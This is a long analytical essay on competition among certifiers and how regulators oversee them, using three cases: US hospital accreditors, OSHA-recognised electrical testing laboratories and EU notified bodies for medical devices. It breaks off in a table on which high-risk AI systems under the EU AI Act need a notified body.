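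Publishing the results gave accreditors a reason to be thorough. DNV has advertised that CMS's report for the 2018 fiscal year showed it had "by far the lowest disparity rate" of the hospital accreditors. This is a company promoting itself, and its market share was so small that the state teams probably visited few of its hospitals. But DNV was competing on strictness, which it could do only because CMS had published an outside measure of it.

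CMS made less use of the results. Between the 2011 and 2021 fiscal years it decided 43 renewal applications from accreditors of all kinds and granted every one without conditions. In 2020, however, it renewed the Joint Commission's hospital programme for only two years, the shortest term of the 24 programmes it had approved. PSQH attributes this largely to pressure over performance, although CMS says it shortened terms generally during the pandemic. Refusing renewal would have left almost 2,900 hospitals needing another accreditor or a state inspection.

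### Whether patients do better

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) examined patient outcomes using Medicare records of 4.2 million admissions to 4,400 hospitals in 2014, for 15 common medical conditions and six types of surgery. The Joint Commission had accredited 2,847 of the hospitals and other accreditors 490, while state agencies inspected the remaining 1,063. The researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for each hospital's size, ownership, location and teaching role. They also compared hospitals within the same region.

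| Outcome | All accredited | State-inspected | Joint Commission | Other accreditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical | 10.2% | 10.6% | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% | 16.0% | 15.8% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

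Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer medical readmissions, and state-inspected hospitals had slightly better patient ratings. The other differences were too small to rule out chance. These included the gap in medical deaths, which missed the strict threshold Lam and colleagues set because they were making several comparisons.

The study found no significant difference between the Joint Commission and its rivals on any of these measures. For medical deaths, the plausible range ran from 0.4 percentage points in the Joint Commission's favour to 0.1 points in its rivals' favour. The study therefore excludes a large effect, but it does not exclude a difference of 0.4 points, which would matter because it amounts to one death in every 250 admissions.

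The comparison with state inspection is the less reliable of the two because the hospitals differ so much. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93 per cent had fewer than 100 beds and 74 per cent were "critical access" hospitals, which are very small and rural. Statistical adjustment can only partly correct for these differences. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those accredited by its rivals are more alike, though the Joint Commission's are larger and more often teach medical students.

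The list of accreditors was based on inspections from 2014 to 2017, so a hospital that changed accreditor may be in the wrong group. When Lam and colleagues separately compared the 2015 results of hospitals accredited in 2014, surgical deaths were significantly lower at Joint Commission hospitals, but medical deaths and readmissions were still similar.

The Joint Commission rejected the study's conclusions. Pellegrini (2019), in a surgeons' bulletin, argued that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is meant to improve, and cited 170 published studies with statistical analyses, of which 79 per cent favoured accreditation or certification. That count is weak evidence about competition, because a study can find that accreditation helps without showing which accreditor helps more. Journals may also be more likely to publish positive results.

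Kayfes compared 97 large hospitals under DNV with 946 under the Joint Commission, using CMS's public data, mostly from 2020 to 2023. Of 24 measures, only deaths from heart failure differed significantly: 11.7 per cent at DNV's hospitals and 11.1 per cent at the Joint Commission's. With 24 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result. The differences were small, but all six death rates were lower at the Joint Commission's hospitals, and five of the six infection rates were lower at DNV's. Kayfes did not adjust for differences between the hospitals, so neither pattern is good evidence about the accreditors.

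Inspections may affect patients only briefly. Barnett and colleagues, cited by Lam and colleagues, found that patients admitted during the week of an unannounced Joint Commission visit were less likely to die, and that death rates then returned to normal. If the effect is that brief, DNV's yearly visits would help in more weeks than the Joint Commission's less frequent ones, but neither would make a difference for nearly all of the year.

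### Laxity, better service or neither

Comparing DNV's hospitals with the Joint Commission's cannot show whether competition made the accreditors more lenient, because the hospitals would still look alike if DNV's arrival had made both accreditors more lenient or both stricter. Only the disparity rates allow a comparison of the Joint Commission's inspections before and after 2008, but the law also changed in that period, and state inspection may have changed too.

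Differences between accreditors' effects on patients are hard to find, partly because hospitals choose their accreditors. A well-run hospital may pick DNV because it likes the ISO system, or the Joint Commission because of its reputation, and its patients would do well in either case. Differences are even harder to find because Medicare's conditions apply whichever accreditor a hospital chooses, as does pressure from insurers and malpractice suits.

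On balance, the evidence suggests that DNV's entry had little or no effect. Eleven years later, the Joint Commission had 87 per cent of accredited hospitals, so it had little need to lower its standards to keep them. Hospitals gained a choice between two styles of inspection, but there is no good evidence that this made patients better or worse off.

The Joint Commission removed about 400 requirements in 2023, then announced it would remove another 714 from its hospital programme, as Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission to cut more than 700 hospital standards in accreditation overhaul* reported. The new model began in January 2026. It also offers hospitals an optional programme of continuous support between inspections, which is closer to DNV's yearly contact with hospitals.

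The Joint Commission's cuts to its requirements could be a response to rivals, since hospitals notice paperwork, but I know of no direct evidence for that. *Reducing the Burden* (2023), published by the Joint Commission, gives the reason as relieving hospitals of requirements that "do not add value". The cuts also began some fifteen years after DNV arrived, which makes competition a less likely explanation. Government policy may better explain the later round. In February 2024 CMS proposed that accreditors use the wording of Medicare's conditions as their minimum requirements, and the Joint Commission's new manual marks those conditions more clearly.

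The number of requirements the Joint Commission deleted does not show that its inspections became easier. Removing a duplicate rule reduces a hospital's work without making its patients less safe. McDermott Will & Emery's *Joint Commission announces key accreditation updates for 2026*, a law firm's briefing, says the core expectations remain the same. MAHQ's *Joint Commission's Accreditation 360* quotes a Joint Commission leader, at second hand, as saying that "fundamentally, the survey process is not changging". The cuts were also limited because the Joint Commission can remove only what it had added to Medicare's conditions.

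### Paid advice and the 2026 rule

A hospital can also pay its accreditor, or the accreditor's sister company, for a mock inspection and help fixing the problems it reveals before the accreditor carries out the real inspection. The Joint Commission has had a consulting affiliate since 1986, 22 years before DNV entered the market, so competition did not create this conflict of interest.

Competition can worsen the conflict of interest when accreditors also sell consulting to the hospitals they accredit. In 2018, after the Wall Street Journal had reported on accreditors' conflicts of interest, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services asked for comments on this practice and received 128. One commenter pointed out that an accreditor earning both accreditation and consulting fees has a reason to avoid annoying a hospital so much that it switches accreditors. Others said an accreditor might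 overlook a client's failings to make its advice look effective, or exaggerate them to sell more advice. About half of the commenters saw no conflict, and most of these were accreditors or facilities that used their consulting services.

CMS also found two cases of an accreditor's inspector working for a facility that the accreditor was inspecting. Many accreditors' board members are senior managers of hospitals that the accreditor inspects. Hospitals can influence an accreditor from the inside, whether or not they can switch to another one.

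In February 2024 CMS proposed to bar accreditors from selling advice to a facility before its first inspection, in the 12 months before a repeat inspection, or in response to a complaint about it. Some commenters replied that Congress had never given CMS power over accreditors' business practices. CMS disagreed, and published a final rule in June 2026 that takes effect on 16 June 2027. According to the American Hospital Association, the final version includes "certain restrictions" on paid consulting. It also requires accreditors to match their basic standards to Medicare's conditions, and their inspectors to take the same basic training as state inspectors. *CMS Administrator Dr. Mehmet Oz*, an article in the laboratory magazine MLO, lists other problems that led to the rule, including accreditors that warned facilities before inspections and facilities that kept their accreditation after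 Medicare had expelled them.

The same rule phases out the second inspections. State inspectors will instead accompany the accreditor's team and grade its work. This spares hospitals a second visit, and an observer can see mistakes that comparing two reports would not reveal. But inspectors are likely to be more careful than usual when they know they are being graded, and the state no longer reaches its own verdict on the hospital, so the new method is not a backcheck. CMS had already suspended the second inspections in March 2020, so they provide no evidence on whether the Joint Commission became more lenient as it removed some 1,100 requirements.

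## Electrical product testing laboratories in the United States

Federal rules once named UL, which gave it a position in electrical testing much like the Joint Commission's in hospitals. The government began to end that position in 1988, twenty years before it ended the Joint Commission's. Several laboratories now compete to certify the same products. The main difference from hospital accreditation is that these laboratories all test against the same published standards.

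OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, requires employers to use certified products in the workplace for 39 categories, which include many kinds of electrical equipment. Only private laboratories that OSHA has approved, called Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories, can certify these products. The requirement applies to employers because OSHA has no authority over manufacturers. Its inspectors check workplace equipment for a laboratory's mark and can fine an employer if the mark is missing. Manufacturers pay for certification because few employers could otherwise buy their products.

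### How a rival opened the market

OSHA, which Congress created in 1970, based many of its early rules on existing fire and electrical codes. In April 1988, it reported in the Federal Register that 23 of its testing provisions named UL or Factory Mutual, a laboratory with roots in the insurance industry, and that 13 of these accepted tests only from those two. Others accepted laboratories "such as" UL, but other laboratories had no way to show that they qualified. OSHA wrote a procedure for this in 1973 but never used it.

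MET, a small testing firm in Baltimore, first applied for OSHA recognition in May 1974. In Compliance's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995), an account sympathetic to MET, describes what followed. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, complained to OSHA in 1976 and 1977, without result. MET sued in 1982, and OSHA settled by promising new rules by March 1984. OSHA conceded that it had created an "OSHA-sponsored equipment testing duopoly", then missed the deadline. MET sued again in 1987. The government's lawyer argued that protecting workers mattered more than a competitive interest, but the judge gave OSHA 120 days to finish. OSHA issued the rule in April 1988 and recognised MET in May 1989.

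The lawyer's argument partly explains the delay. OSHA had no complaint about UL's work, and it would have shared the blame if a newcomer had approved a dangerous product. The pressure to open the market came from a competition agency and a firm that was losing money.

UL did not oppose the change at first, and its representative told a 1984 hearing that UL did not want OSHA to single it out. But the 1988 rule gave UL and Factory Mutual five years of temporary recognition without the limits that applied to other laboratories. MET could certify only to a few dozen listed standards and only from its Baltimore site, while UL could adopt new standards at once and open laboratories in Hong Kong, Taiwan and Japan. When the five years ended, OSHA let the arrangement continue. MET sued a third time, and UL joined the case to argue that OSHA had no power to correct unfairness between competitors.

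During the dispute, an OSHA auditor reported that some UL programmes appeared to go beyond what the rules allowed. UL was accepting test data from manufacturers and letting some of them do part of the evaluation. Suspending UL would have disrupted much of American industry, and nobody had shown that the programmes were dangerous. In March 1995 OSHA reinterpreted its rules so that any recognised laboratory could use outside data under set conditions, as long as the laboratory made the final decision. It gave UL full recognition three months later.

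This loosening of the rules followed the practices of UL, the dominant laboratory, and its small rival objected. UL may have started the programmes partly to keep customers who now had a choice, so competition may still have contributed. But OSHA accepted the programmes because it could not do without UL, a problem that comes from having too few certifiers.

### Recognition, audits and removal

To be recognized by OSHA, a laboratory must be able to test products and follow up at the factory, be independent of the companies that make, sell or use those products, and have fair procedures for complaints. OSHA considered letting laboratories declare that they met these conditions, but dropped the idea after commenters warned that incompetent firms would declare themselves qualified and that employers could not tell which marks to trust.

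OSHA recognises laboratories for particular test standards and sites, so a laboratory can enter the market by testing a single type of product. To add a standard or a site, it must apply again, as the laboratory in OSHA's *Bay Area Compliance Laboratories* (2026) did. OSHA can also narrow what laboratories may do, as it did in February 2026 when it removed some test standards from the programme's list and changed the scope of several laboratories.

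According to OSHA's *Definition and Requirements for a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2024), there were 21 recognised laboratories in November 2024. One of them, TÜV SÜD Product Services of Germany, has since given up its recognition (OSHA, 2026). About three organisations apply each year, and OSHA usually rejects two of them before a site visit. A successful applicant with one site and two test standards pays OSHA about $44,500 in fees and travel costs, and each further standard adds $2,490. Those sums would not deter a serious firm, but matching a large laboratory's range of standards would cost far more.

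OSHA tries to audit every laboratory each year and estimates that it carries out 48 audits, or a little over two per laboratory. In a typical audit, one auditor spends two days on site and looks at some of the laboratory's work, such as the number of tests performed and the accuracy of the paperwork. Fees from the laboratories cover the programme's costs, so it avoids the budget problem that McAllister saw in "auditing the auditors". OSHA's fee calculation assumes only 8,352 hours of direct staff time a year, equivalent to four full-time employees.

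When OSHA audits laboratories, it does not recheck the products they have approved. In 1988 it said it might later examine approved products itself to see whether they met the standards, but its 2024 account of the programme mentions no such tests. OSHA therefore knows much more about how laboratories keep records than about how often they pass products that don't meet the standards.

A laboratory must apply to renew its recognition every five years. MET applied for its first renewal in August 1993 and received it in November 1996, according to OSHA (2002). Recognition continues while OSHA considers an application, so delays do little harm to a laboratory, but they weaken the threat of losing recognition. OSHA generally does not visit for a renewal if it has visited the laboratory's main sites in the previous 18 months.

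Before revoking recognition, OSHA must tell the laboratory what is wrong and give it time to correct the fault. The laboratory can then demand a hearing, at which OSHA must prove its case. Revocation seems to be rare, but ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008) reported one example, Applied Research Laboratories. OSHA could revoke the firm's recognition because its clients had other laboratories to use, but it could not have done the same to UL in 1995.

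### Many laboratories, one standard

OSHA accepts published technical standards rather than writing its own. Industry, users, public officials and other experts help draft these standards, mostly through bodies such as the American National Standards Institute. When OSHA made its rule in 1988, UL had developed most of the standards in use, so its competitors were largely certifying products against UL standards. This gave UL influence over the tests, but UL could not relax a published standard for its own clients without also relaxing it for its rivals' clients.

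A shared standard limits what a manufacturer can gain by certificate shopping. If a standard requires a casing to stay below a certain temperature during a set test, a casing that runs far too hot will fail at any competent laboratory, so only the maker of a borderline product has much reason to try another laboratory. Some shopping is still possible, and the 1988 rule did not require manufacturers to disclose earlier failures. But laboratories have much less room for leniency than hospital inspection teams, which choose what to look at during a visit of a few days.

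The laboratory's work continues after it issues the certificate. It must inspect production at the factory, because a manufacturer could submit a well-made sample and then switch to cheaper parts. It must also check how companies use its mark on products already on sale. These duties give the laboratory a continuing relationship with each client, and so more future income to lose if it is caught cheating.

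A laboratory could also save money most easily on factory inspections. The 1988 rule required oversight only "to the extent needed" for each product and let the laboratory decide how much that was. A laboratory that wanted to undercut its rivals could make fewer or shorter visits without changing its tests, much as Lytton's certifiers cut inspection costs. OSHA has set some limits. It barred MET from replacing factory visits with registration under ISO 9000, the family of management standards that DNV later used in hospitals.

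OSHA allows laboratories to accept each other's tests and certificates but treats this as a business decision, so a laboratory may refuse another's results even when both use the same standard. If a large laboratory refuses a smaller one's results, a manufacturer that moves between them may have to pay for the same test twice. In 1995 UL had well over 90 per cent of the market for certifying components, the parts that go into finished products, so its decisions about whose results to accept could greatly affect its rivals.

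### Prices, speed and false marks

OSHA expected the 1988 rule to lower fees and speed up testing. It reasoned that the existing laboratories had little reason to cut costs, because a testing fee is a small part of the cost of most products and manufacturers would rarely refuse to pay it. Delay was often the larger expense, because a manufacturer earns nothing from a product that is waiting for a certificate. OSHA admitted it had no numbers to show that the benefits would exceed the costs.

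The evidence is not much better now. *Lenny and Goliath* reported in 1995 that manufacturers could get quotes from several laboratories, that costs had fallen and that waiting times had "dramatically improved", but it gave no prices or times. MET's certification staff grew from one to 25 by 1992, which at least shows that manufacturers wanted an alternative. Yet UL still had at least 80 per cent of the market for certifying finished electrical products in 1995. OSHA had predicted between 25 and 50 applicants, but 36 years after the rule took effect it recognised only 21 laboratories.

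Manufacturers' support for the scheme is better evidence, since they pay the fees. In 2008 OSHA asked for comments on a European Commission proposal to let suppliers of certain electrical products declare for themselves that their goods met the standards. OSHA (2010) decided to keep independent certification. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association had taken the same position, and its president called the laboratory programme "efficient and cost-effective", according to EC&M's *NEMA Position on SDoC Endorsed by OSHA*. American manufacturers may also have liked a rule that made business harder for importers, so their praise does not prove that testing is cheap.

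Competition has made the marks harder to interpret. Before the 1988 rule, one contractors' association warned that the public relied on familiar labels and could be "greatly confused" by a change. Each laboratory now has its own mark, and the manufacturer usually applies it at the factory, which makes counterfeiting possible. Wake Tech (2026), a North Carolina college, warns staff about counterfeit labels and about unapproved laboratories whose marks resemble approved ones. NSF's *Electrical Product Compliance for the U.S. and Canadian Markets* calls counterfeiting "a real problem" and recommends checking a product against the laboratory's online list. NSF sells certification, so it has an interest in the warning, and neither source estimates how common counterfeits are. Counterfeiting is also a separate problem from a laboratory wrongly approving a product, because no laboratory has approved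 a product with a counterfeit mark.

### Whether products became less safe

No good study has examined whether competition changed the quality of certification. Researchers would need to retest certified products bought from shops and factories, and compare failure rates between laboratories and, if possible, before and after 1988. OSHA found in 1988 that the old system produced safe equipment and predicted that the new one would too, but it has not published anything like the disparity rates for hospital accreditors. It also declines to compare the quality of laboratories, so a careful laboratory cannot cite an official score as DNV did.

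OSHA's programme has had no obvious disaster, which is mildly reassuring, but other bodies could also notice a lax laboratory. In the 1980s the products that laboratories tested for safety were worth an estimated $20 billion to $30 billion, and OSHA's rules affected only about a tenth of that. Much of the other demand for testing comes from building codes and liability insurers. Local governments can generally decide which laboratories' certificates to accept under their own codes, and North Carolina keeps its own list of approved laboratories. A laboratory known for easy passes could therefore keep OSHA's recognition and still lose business, so it is hard to credit OSHA's supervision alone for the programme's record.

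### Foreign control of test laboratories

OSHA judges a laboratory's independence by its commercial ties. Its main special condition for foreign laboratories is a trade measure that lets it restrict applicants from countries that do not recognise American laboratories. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relies on private laboratories to test whether electronic equipment complies with its radio rules. In 2025 it went further than OSHA by deciding to stop recognising laboratories owned or controlled by governments that the United States classes as foreign adversaries, including China's.

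On 8 September 2025 the FCC gave notice that it intended to begin withdrawing recognition from TUV Rheinland/CCIC (Ningbo), a laboratory in China with links to the Chinese inspection company CCIC. It had renewed the laboratory's recognition less than six months earlier. The FCC was concerned about national security and did not want to rely on test results from a laboratory that a hostile government could influence.

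More competition would not solve the problem of compromised laboratories, because a manufacturer needs only one pass and a single compromised laboratory can provide it, even if its rivals are honest. Excluding laboratories based on who owns them addresses that risk, but it also removes some that may test accurately, and manufacturers with factories in China will have fewer laboratories nearby. If many laboratories leave the market, those that remain may be able to charge more.

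### Why settled tests matter

Electrical certification works as well as it does largely because others can repeat the tests. A laboratory overloads or heats a sample and compares the result with a published limit. An insurer or rival laboratory that doubts a certificate can buy the product and run the test again. Even if this seldom happens, a laboratory that issues a false pass risks being caught, because the product is on sale for others to test.

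The 1988 rule distinguished ordinary testing, against published standards, from "experimental" testing of new products, in which a laboratory has to adapt an existing test or devise one. OSHA warned that a laboratory well qualified for ordinary testing might be incapable of experimental testing. It required laboratories to submit their experimental tests so that it could judge whether they provided adequate safety.

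Experimental testing brings back the risks that a shared standard reduces. Laboratories could compete for a client by proposing easier tests, and a small supervisory staff would have to recognise that a new test was too easy, with no accepted result for comparison. OSHA found these risks acceptable because it believed that only a small percentage of cases had no existing standard. The American laboratories' record would be a poor guide to a field where most products were new, or where certifiers had to weigh evidence instead of taking measurements, as European certifiers of medical devices often do.

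## Notified bodies for medical devices in the European Union

Before a company can sell a pacemaker or an artificial hip in the European Union, a private certifier has to approve the device. EU law calls this certifier a *notified body*, because a national government has licensed ("designated") it and notified the European Commission. The body audits the manufacturer's quality controls and, for riskier devices, reviews the evidence that the device is safe and works. This takes more judgement than running a published test on an electrical product, so two competent bodies can more easily disagree about the same device.

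The rules sort devices into four classes by risk. Sticking plasters are in Class I, dental fillings in Class IIa, X-ray machines in Class IIb and pacemakers in Class III, according to Building Better Healthcare's *Undercover probe reveals continuing failures in medical device regulations* (2012). Manufacturers can vouch for most Class I products themselves but need a notified body to assess the others. A device that passes carries the CE mark and can be sold throughout the EU.

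Each country's authority appoints and controls its own notified bodies, according to written evidence in the UK Parliament's *Regulation of medical implants*, given when Britain was still in the EU. But a manufacturer anywhere in the world can hire a body from any member state, as long as that body's licence covers the type of device. The manufacturer pays the fees.

### Choosing a certifier and a country

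This arrangement lets a manufacturer shop for a lenient notified body, and for a country whose authority supervises its bodies loosely. A strict authority can remove lax bodies in its own country, but it must still admit devices that lax bodies have certified abroad.

National authorities also have weak reasons to be strict. Suppose a country has 2 per cent of the EU's patients. If a bad device sells evenly across the market, that country suffers about 2 per cent of the harm, while its notified body keeps the whole fee. This matters even if the country isn't deliberately courting business, because an authority with too few inspectors will also let lax bodies survive.

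Notified bodies' verdicts varied even within a single country. Cohen (2011), a journalist at the medical journal BMJ, reported in *Europeans are left to their own devices* that a meeting at the British regulator had noted discrepancies between them.

Patients and surgeons could do little to punish a lax notified body. The CE mark looks the same whichever body grants it, apart from a small identification number. In 2012 the Royal College of Surgeons and the British Orthopaedic Association were still asking for a database showing which implants had a licence and on what basis.

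### What TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants for many thousands of women. In 2010 it emerged that PIP had been filling them with low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical-grade silicone. Its notified body, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, had audited PIP's quality system and visited its factory, but had not tested the implants or examined PIP's business records.

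Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000 after PIP became insolvent. According to Brick Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, she argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV that the silicone was not the approved kind.

An audit of a quality system mostly checks whether a company has sound procedures and follows them. It works well against carelessness but badly against fraud, because a dishonest company can show the auditor false records. To catch PIP, TÜV would have needed evidence that PIP did not control, such as a chemical test on an implant taken from a hospital.

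The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case on 16 February 2017. It found that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through a manufacturer's business records. But if a body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take the steps needed to meet its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but left national courts to decide whether those people could claim damages (Palmer and Campbell 2017, *Defective medical devices*).

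When a body's duty depends on evidence, it will find less evidence if it examines less. Clear liability to patients would have worked against this by making it expensive to pass a device wrongly. But an injured woman's chance of compensation depended on the country where she sued, as Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017), a law firm's commentary, also points out.

The PIP case is weak evidence that competition between certifiers fails, though it is sometimes cited as proof. Nothing in the case shows that PIP had tried other bodies, or that TÜV had relaxed its standards to keep a client. A single European certifier with the same duties could have missed the same fraud. But competition may have made it harder for any one body to do more than the rules required. A body that paid for its own chemical tests would have had higher costs than its rivals, and honest manufacturers would have had little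 reason to choose it.

### The hip implant that did not exist

The BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tested the system more directly in 2012. Undercover reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer and invented a metal-on-metal hip, the Changi TMH, modelled on an implant that had been recalled worldwide for safety reasons. Their dossier stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body, so a certifier could see the problem just by reading it (Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012)).

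The reporters approached 14 of the EU's 78 notified bodies, in five countries. Only four raised concerns about the implant, according to the news site Mesh Medical Device News Desk. The reporters then sent the full dossier to one body, in Slovakia. Godlee (2012), the BMJ's editor, recounted in *Undercover action* that it accepted the design and said it would approve the hip subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit. A Czech body also gave provisional approval, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. Neither body issued a certificate, and because there was no factory, the visit would presumably have exposed the hoax.

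Some notified bodies used leniency as a selling point. They competed on price, speed and promised success rates, and quoted between €2,750 and €50,000 for a certificate. Only a few said they would insist on a clinical study. One Hungarian body said clients rarely, "if ever", failed. An official at ITC, a Czech body, said ITC was on the manufacturer's side and not the patients', though ITC later said it had acted "in full accordance with the law".

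The investigation also covered ITC's partner company in Seoul. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) described a presentation there that in effect promised to guarantee access to the European market. The partner asked for $17,000, four times what ITC's own office had suggested, according to The Daily Telegraph's *Faulty medical implants investigation* (2012). For another $12,000, a sister company would advise on the application. EU rules barred notified bodies from selling such advice. The president called the two companies independent, but an employee said the same people worked for both.

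A manager there said that the company had never had a case rejected. The Hong Kong partner of a Slovak body also claimed a 100 per cent success rate. A perfect record doesn't prove that a body passes every application, because its partner may screen out or fix bad ones before the review. But manufacturers willing to pay four times the price were probably buying the promise of a pass. ITC's Korean partner later dismissed the meeting as "simply a private talk" that had included exaggeration.

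The accused countries and companies disputed parts of the story. A Hungarian government inquiry found that none of its notified bodies had certified the hip, signed a contract or even made an offer (Hungarian government's *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*). This finding doesn't answer the reporters' main charge against Hungary, that officials had advised them on relabelling Chinese devices as European. Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, accepted in *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article* that the practices of three bodies might raise serious questions. It made its code of conduct compulsory for members, but a lax body could avoid the code by not joining.

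The 14 bodies were not a random sample, so they cannot show what share of all notified bodies was lax. But that share hardly matters for certificate shopping, because a manufacturer needed only one willing body to certify its device for sale in every member state.

The law already forbade manufacturers from applying to several bodies at once, but that did little to stop them from seeking out a lenient one. The reporters asked for quotations to find out which bodies were accommodating, then sent a full application to only one. UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* quoted MPs as "shocked" that manufacturers could shop around for the least stringent regime.

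There is less evidence that competition has made notified bodies increasingly lax. An employee of a Turkish notified body told the reporters that bodies were lowering their standards to attract work. This is direct testimony, but from only one person, and the investigation had no earlier verdicts to compare with those of 2012.

### Stricter licensing and the shortage that followed

After the scandals, the EU introduced *joint assessments*, in which experts from the Commission and other countries' authorities inspect a notified body alongside its home authority. This deals with shopping between countries for a lenient authority, because no authority can now license a body without others inspecting it too.

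The number of notified bodies fell from 75 to 58 over several years. *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* attributes the fall to scrutiny promised by Jeremy Hunt, then the British health secretary. But Hunt had power only over British bodies, so the joint assessments probably contributed more to it.

In 2017 the EU replaced its old directive with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which raised the requirements and made every notified body apply for a new licence. It also dealt with the weaknesses that the two scandals had exposed:

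- Notified bodies must make unannounced visits to factories and test samples, which TÜV had no general duty to do at PIP.
- Manufacturers must tell a new notified body about earlier refusals and withdrawn applications, so a body can see whether a client is shopping.
- National authorities must review a sample of the files that their notified bodies have assessed and check the conclusions. This is a backcheck on paper, although the authority that licensed the body carries it out.

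The stricter licences took a long time to grant. The British company BSI received the first in January 2019, and by February 2020 only 11 bodies had one. By the end of that year 18 did, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). The rules began to apply to manufacturers in 2021, so a fraction of the 58 old bodies had to reassess the devices that all of them had certified.

The EU responded by extending the deadlines several times. *Medical devices*, an article by the law firm A&O Shearman, attributes the extensions to the notified bodies' lack of capacity. The Commission wanted to prevent device shortages and give everyone time to catch up (RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*). But the extensions kept devices on sale under certificates from the old regime, which the EU had judged too lax.

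The figures below come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which regularly surveys all the notified bodies for the Commission. The counts of applications and certificates are cumulative totals under the MDR since 2019. The 53 bodies in 2026 include one that certifies only laboratory diagnostics, which have a separate regulation.

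| Date | Notified bodies | Applications | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 41 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| February 2024 | 45 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| February 2025 | 51 | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 53 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The gap of almost 15,000 between applications and certificates in 2026 does not measure the queue, because the applications include 9,724 requests to change existing certificates, as well as cases that manufacturers withdrew, and one application can lead to several certificates. The bodies seem to be catching up, since they issued about 5,800 certificates and received about 4,400 applications in the year to February 2026, although a few of them changed how they count.

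Waits for certification are still long. Of the bodies that had certified a quality system, 62 per cent typically took 13 to 18 months after signing a contract. If a product also needed its own certificate, 31 per cent of bodies took 19 to 24 months and another 10 per cent took longer. Before that, manufacturers waited under two months for a contract in 65 per cent of cases, but over six months in about 5 per cent.

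Incomplete applications cause delays, as do the notified bodies themselves. In February 2026, only 14 of the 52 bodies that certify devices under the MDR said that more than half of the applications they received were complete. New rules are hard to follow at first, and a manufacturer that sends an incomplete file has to wait while the body asks for the rest.

The strictness of notified bodies is harder to measure than their speed. By February 2026 they had refused 989 applications, about 3 per cent. The most common reasons were that the device fell outside the body's licence or that the application was incomplete. A catch-all category, which includes devices that didn't meet the requirements, made up about a fifth of the recorded reasons. A low refusal rate could mean that the bodies are lax, or that they keep asking questions until the manufacturer fixes the problem or gives up.

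More than half of the EU's device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the new rules, according to a study by the consultancy EY described in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. Some of the dropped products may have been unsafe, but others were probably just not profitable enough to justify the cost of a new certificate. Patients lose when those unprofitable products disappear, and there is no list of dangerous devices kept off the market to weigh against that loss.

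The shortage may have helped notified bodies resist pressure from clients, because a threat to leave has little force when a body has a full order book, especially if every other body also has a long queue. The threat will regain its force as the queues shorten. Staff numbers at notified bodies fell in 2025 for the first time in over a decade as their workload dropped, according to Team-NB's survey. The next few years will therefore test the new rules on shopping more severely than the years of shortage did.

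Adding more bodies may not have shortened the queue much, because a few large ones issue most of the certificates. Of the 41 bodies in Team-NB's survey, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each by the end of 2025, while 33 had issued fewer than 300. Half had issued 68 or fewer each, together less than a tenth of the total. Since small certifiers have less to lose from wrongly certifying a device, a supervisor with limited staff would do well to check them most closely.

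### The Commission's proposal of December 2025

In October 2024 the European Parliament called on the Commission to amend the rules. The Commission had already begun evaluating them that year (UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*), and on 16 December 2025 it proposed a revision that would reduce the number of assessments. Certificates, which now last five years, would have no expiry date, and notified bodies would instead carry out periodic reviews that depend on a device's risk (Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025)).

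The proposal would also move some products into lower risk classes, including reusable surgical instruments and some software (Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025)). Many of these would no longer need a notified body. The bodies would have more time for riskier devices, but manufacturers would vouch for those products themselves. Whether that is wise depends on how often notified bodies find serious faults in such products, and refusal figures do not measure that.

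The Commission wants stronger oversight of notified bodies and did not propose loosening their licensing to increase their number. According to the European Parliament's summary, the EU would need extra resources for this oversight.

In March 2026 the proposal was still before Parliament (European Parliamentary Research Service 2026). The law firm Simmons & Simmons expected adoption by the summer (*EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* 2026). That forecast was optimistic, since the law needs the agreement of both Parliament and national governments.

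The Commission could act alone on a narrower measure, and on 5 May 2026 it adopted a regulation on how notified bodies carry out assessments, to make those assessments more consistent (I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update*). Manufacturers have less to gain from choosing one body over another when procedures are consistent, although consistent procedures cannot remove differences in judgement.

### Which AI systems need a notified body

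The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses notified bodies for some of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Type of AI system | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| AI in a product that already needs a notified body, such as many medical devices | A notified body, as part of the product's normal assessment |
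| Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance | A notified body, unless the developer has fully applied official EU standards and chooses to check the system itself |
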